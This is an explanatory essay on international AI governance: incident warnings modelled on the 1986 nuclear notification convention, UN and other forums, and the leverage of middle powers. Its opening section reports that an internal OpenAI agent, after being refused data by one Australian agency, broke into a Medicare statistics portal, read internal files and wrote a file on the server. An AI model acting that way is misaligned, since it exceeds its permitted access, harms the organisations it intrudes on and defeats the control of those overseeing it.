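On 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it read internal program files and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach, according to Mynavi News'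 *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). OpenAI reported it on 10 September by emailing a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Nobody at Services Australia noticed OpenAI's email until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. By then, 92 days had passed since the breach. OpenAI had taken 54 days to record it and another 29 to report it. The company attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

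A non-aligned government such as Indonesia's could probably have expected a similar email, since OpenAI says it notified the organisations concerned, but it would have had no clear right to one. Under California's law, developers report to state offices, and the channel that Washington and Beijing are planning would warn only those two governments. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was able to speak to Altman in New York about the breach. Many governments have neither that access nor a security team that checks its email every day.

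Australia wants the right to be told about AI incidents. It has accepted 18 recommendations, one of which asks officials to consider requiring that incidents be reported within a set time, but there is no rule or starting date yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties". Any country can pass such a law without US or Chinese approval, but a foreign developer has more reason to obey it in a market it wants to keep.

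### A warning system from 1986

Governments dealt with a similar problem after the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not announce it until the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States, China and Russia are all parties, so each has accepted a duty to warn any country that might be harmed by its civilian nuclear accidents, whether or not that country is an ally.

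The convention works as follows:

- The duty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety.
- The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where.
- It must then send whatever information could help them limit the harm, and answer their questions promptly.
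- The IAEA passes the warning on to other governments.
- Each government names a contact who can be reached at any hour.

An AI version would need a different trigger, such as unauthorised access by an agent, which Triolo expects to prompt warnings through the bilateral channel. Like that channel, it would depend on national rules that require developers to report incidents. If companies had been required to tell their own government within 72 hours, and that government had then been required to warn the affected country within 24 hours, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 16 August, 25 days before OpenAI's email. A contact on duty at all hours would also have saved most of the nine days that the news took to pass through the Australian government.

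No warning system could have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. To find breaches sooner, developers would have to search their records more often, and governments would have to monitor their own networks better.

The 1986 convention also relies heavily on good faith. The government responsible decides whether an accident is serious enough to report, and faces no penalty if it stays silent. In 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers later traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its facilities had released it. Staying silent about an AI incident would be easier, because a stray agent leaves no fallout for neighbouring countries to measure. A register kept by an independent body would help, since a country that found strange activity on its network could compare it with incidents elsewhere. In October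 about 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed such a register, which they said should eventually be public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

The convention lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI convention would probably have to do the same for military AI systems, or neither the United States nor China would join.

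### From receiving a warning to casting a vote

Warnings are one of five ways to take part. The others give a country more influence, but they are harder to get.

| Form | What the country gains | What it has to bring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving warnings | Time to protect its systems | A contact on duty and technical staff | No influence on the rules |
| Consultation before the two powers settle a rule | A chance to point out harm while the text can still change | Officials who follow the talks | The powers can ignore the advice |
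| Hosting or running tests | Its own knowledge of what models can do | Experts, compute and access to models | A company or government can refuse access |
| Joining an agreement later on equal terms | The same rights and duties as the founders | Acceptance of a text that others wrote | The founders may keep a veto over changes |
| Voting | A share in the decision | Allies | The great powers can stay out |

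A country can most easily get the two powers to consult it when they need its consent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, some of which were on other countries' territory. Soviet inspectors would have to visit American bases in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, so the United States signed a separate agreement with those five governments to allow the inspections. It had also consulted its allies through a NATO group during the negotiations.

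Malaysia and Brazil would be in a similar position if a US–China limit on training required inspections of their data centres. They are not US treaty allies, so they should ask to be consulted before the text is final, while they could still seriously threaten to refuse inspectors. Even a thirty-day comment period would improve on the November chip rule, which took effect three days after it was announced.

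Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). Kenya and Singapore have taken part in the AI safety institutes' joint exercises, so the skills can be learned. Getting access to models before release is harder. Until October, the Trump administration was blocking American developers from giving even Britain's AI Security Institute early access, and a Kenyan institute could expect no better. After release, it could test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission and American models through ordinary paid accounts.

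Joining later is worth little if the agreement fixes who has which rights. The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a state as a nuclear power only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India could never have joined as one. An AI agreement could avoid this by basing its duties on what a model can do, rather than on which countries had frontier models when it was signed. A Brazilian company that built a frontier model in 2030 would then face the same tests as OpenAI or Alibaba.

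### What the existing forums can do

A non-aligned country that wants to take part in decisions can choose from many forums, but none of them can bind the United States or China on AI. The table shows the US and Chinese positions on each forum.

| Forum | What it can do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence each year | Opposes | Supports |
| UN Global Dialogue | Bring governments together to talk | Opposes | Supports |
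| World AI Cooperation Organization | Promote cooperation among its members | Stays outside | Founded it |
| AI summit in India | Issue a voluntary declaration | Signed, but rejects global governance | Signed |
| BRICS | Issue joint statements | Hostile to the group | Member; supports |
| ASEAN | Agree voluntary guidance by consensus | No clear position on its AI work | No clear position on its AI work |
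| G20 | Issue joint statements by consensus | Host in 2026; opposes global AI rules | Member; supports |

The UN panel has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General picked from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. AP (2026) reported that China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Two Americans and two Chinese are among the members, who serve until February 2029. The panel's job is to summarise existing research in an annual report. It cannot regulate anyone or demand data from a developer.

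The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), besides the shortage of experts, the report described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. A fuller report is due in 2027. By late September the panel had also issued its first shorter paper on a single theme, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad. For a country with no testing institute, the panel's reports are probably the most useful service the UN now offers, because they are free and come from scientists whom neither power chose alone.

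The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6–7 July, with co-chairs from Estonia and El Salvador. Before the meeting, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, told UN News in an interview carried by allAfrica that frontier developers were basically concentrated in two countries, which "leaves other countries with a lot of questions". Governments can ask those questions at the Dialogue, but developers don't have to answer. Both the panel and the Dialogue are limited to non-military uses, so they could not take up the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

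Twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and its broad aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South" (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Whether members can influence Chinese developers will depend much more on WAICO's powers and voting rules than on these aims. A useful early test would be whether WAICO warns Indonesia about an incident involving a Chinese model.

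More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They could agree because the text was voluntary and general. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

BRICS includes China and Russia as well as several of the most important non-aligned countries, among them India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025, its leaders called for the UN to lead on AI governance. The same day, Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on countries that sided with the group's "anti-American policies". His threat was not about AI, but a government that speaks through BRICS has to consider how he might react.

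ASEAN, the association of South-east Asian states, decides by consensus and has no power over AI developers. It published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and Matt Thistlethwaite, Australia's assistant foreign minister, expects cybercrime and AI to feature prominently on its agenda, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. Four of the five countries in the November chip rule are ASEAN members, and each has so far dealt with Washington separately. They could at least agree to share AI incident warnings, which would need no outsider's approval.

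The G20 is the only forum in the table where both presidents plan to appear this month. The host has a lot of power over who attends. Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the Miami summit. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and may be more willing to put AI safety on the agenda.

### Who should talk first?

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison argued that the United States and China were the only AI superpowers and should begin talking before the technology spread further, with a global order to follow. Two governments can also move faster than 190 and discuss secrets they would never put before the UN.

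The history of nuclear testing gives this argument some support. Eight non-aligned countries, among them India, Brazil and Sweden, joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1962. They proposed a compromise on verification, in which an international commission of scientists would analyse data from existing monitoring stations, but the talks remained deadlocked. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed on a partial ban in ten days, mainly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. They then opened the treaty to all countries, and most signed.

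But the founders also gave themselves a veto over amendments. In 1991 a group of mostly non-aligned members used the treaty's rules to convene a conference on extending the ban to underground tests. The United States opposed the change, so it failed. Countries that join a finished agreement may therefore share its benefits for decades without being able to improve it.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, would include all countries from the start. At the launch of WAICO he said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that speaks at the UN together with China, wants frameworks that guarantee those countries fair inclusion. The best argument for including everyone is that AI incidents do not stay in the countries that build the models. A more practical argument is that if China and the United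 States set a limit alone, developers could move to a country that had never agreed to it.

Universal talks can move quickly. Governments adopted the 1986 convention on nuclear accident notification within five months of Chernobyl, though they had just seen the accident and were agreeing only to send warnings. Limits can take much longer to bring into force. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. So there is a reasonable case for holding universal talks on AI warnings now, but a weak one for delaying a training limit until 190 governments agree on it.

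A third camp wants to organise the middle powers first. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together, because those not at the table were "on the menu". In September he and 21 other leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed a statement by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The signatories included the leaders of Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Kazakhstan.

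The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls for compulsory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to "trusted evaluation" for countries in all regions. It also calls on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

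Stubb would like a body similar to the IAEA inside the UN, but he would accept another home for it if others rejected a UN body. Støre prefers the G7 and the G20, which he considers more focused (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). This flexibility is sensible, given Washington's hostility to the UN panel. It also shows that the signatories agree on what they want from others but have not yet agreed on what they would do together if others refused.

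Each of these positions fits a different kind of decision, so they conflict less than their advocates suggest. The United States and China have to settle limits on their own most capable models, because nobody else can make them comply. Warnings should cover every country from the start. Middle powers can organise before a bilateral text appears, so that they have something to bargain with when it does.

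### What could middle powers bargain with?

A large market is the most obvious asset. Suppose that following a safety rule costs a developer $300 million a year, no matter how many countries adopt it, and that the developer earns $50 million a year in profit from each of ten countries. The developer would leave any one country rather than comply. If seven acted together, it would comply, because leaving all seven would cost it $350 million a year in profit. A coalition of ten could therefore lose up to three members and still succeed. If each country wrote a different rule that cost $100 million a year to follow, the developer would leave them all.

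These figures are invented, and real companies also care about their reputation and future growth. But the example shows why a non-binding common text like the September statement could matter. If its signatories wrote the same reporting rule into national law, together they would be worth more to a developer than any one of them alone.

The EU is the best test of market leverage because it has already tried to use it. Its market has about 450 million people, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,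 whichever is higher.

The results so far are mixed. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, a far stricter rule than anything Australia had. However, Meta refused to sign, and in 2024 it kept some new models out of Europe, citing uncertain regulation. Companies would find it easier to leave a smaller market than the EU's.

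The Medicare breach also exposes a gap in the EU's rules. The Act covers models on the European market, but the agent that entered the portal was an internal one without the usual public safeguards. If the portal had been in Portugal, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report. The case gives a reason to doubt what Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October, that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

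EU law also applies to companies and gives the EU little power over the US government. The Commission can fine OpenAI, but it could not have stopped the June directive that cut off Anthropic's foreign users, or the block on early access for British testers. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. The EU is large enough to resist some of this pressure, but Brazil is more exposed. In 2025 Trump put a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly over Brazil's treatment of American social media companies.

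Non-aligned countries would gain more by offering their minerals, energy and capital in exchange for commitments than by threatening to withhold them. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, and Malaysia has one of the few large rare-earth refineries outside China. But if Malaysia stopped exporting refined rare earths, it would hurt its own workers at once and AI developers only slowly. The Gulf states can withhold investment, but their own AI plans depend on American chips. A host country could instead offer land, power and a data-centre permit on condition that the developer reports any incident affecting the country within 72 hours. Several hosts could adopt the same condition, so that a developer could not avoid it by choosing another of them.

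Governments can also deal with companies directly. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA replied that the text had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Such a promise is still useful as a first draft of a law, but without a law, a company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

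### Delay, dilution and bloc capture

Most of what non-aligned countries need would not slow the US–China talks, though officials in Washington and Beijing may worry that adding participants would. The two governments could open their incident channel immediately and forward warnings to an affected third country without giving it a say in the talks. Consultation would take time, but a fixed period of thirty days is short compared with the two years between the 2024 Geneva meeting and the next agreement to talk.

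Dilution is a more serious danger. More than 80 countries backed the Indian declaration partly because it required so little of them. A wide forum also has to cover development, languages, jobs and culture, which matter to its members but have little to do with a cyber threshold. Still, small groups write vague texts too. The American and Chinese governments promised each other only an exchange of views, and the White House accord of six companies doesn't define any dangerous ability. The remedy is to write separate agreements, one that gives all countries a simple duty to warn and another that sets detailed limits for the few that train frontier models. A government could then reject one without weakening the other.

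American officials' main fear is that rivals would take control of a universal body. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission to the UN said in February that Washington would not give authority over AI to bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence. WAICO, which has its headquarters in Shanghai and includes Russia among its founders, will do little to reassure her. The UN is also becoming more divided. In late November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and the EU (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). According to the Russian news agency RAPSI, Russia wrote the draft, which supports the panel and the Dialogue. European governments had voted for the panel nine months earlier, so they probably objected to the text or its sponsor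 rather than to the panel.

Washington could also capture the alternative Lovelace offered, a club of "like-minded nations", by choosing which countries counted as like-minded. Non-aligned countries have good reason to avoid depending on either version. Kazakhstan joined WAICO in July and signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement in September. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, seems to be seeking a place in both camps, much as other countries buy chips from both powers.

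Keeping the science separate from the voting would help. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the UN's AI panel needs both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence. He says such institutions decline when they lose that balance. Governments can decide what questions the panel should study, but they should not be able to edit its findings on what models can do.

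Where countries do vote, the rules can stop either bloc from winning alone. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on harmful chemicals by a two-thirds vote, but only if the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The November draft would have fallen short of two-thirds, with 58% of the vote excluding abstentions. The appointment of the panel would have passed easily, with 98%. An AI body could use the same rule with different groups, such as countries that train frontier models and countries that mainly use them. Since almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese, each power would in effect have a veto over limits on its own developers. Non-aligned countries might accept that if they had a veto too, and if the duty to warn them applied without a vote.
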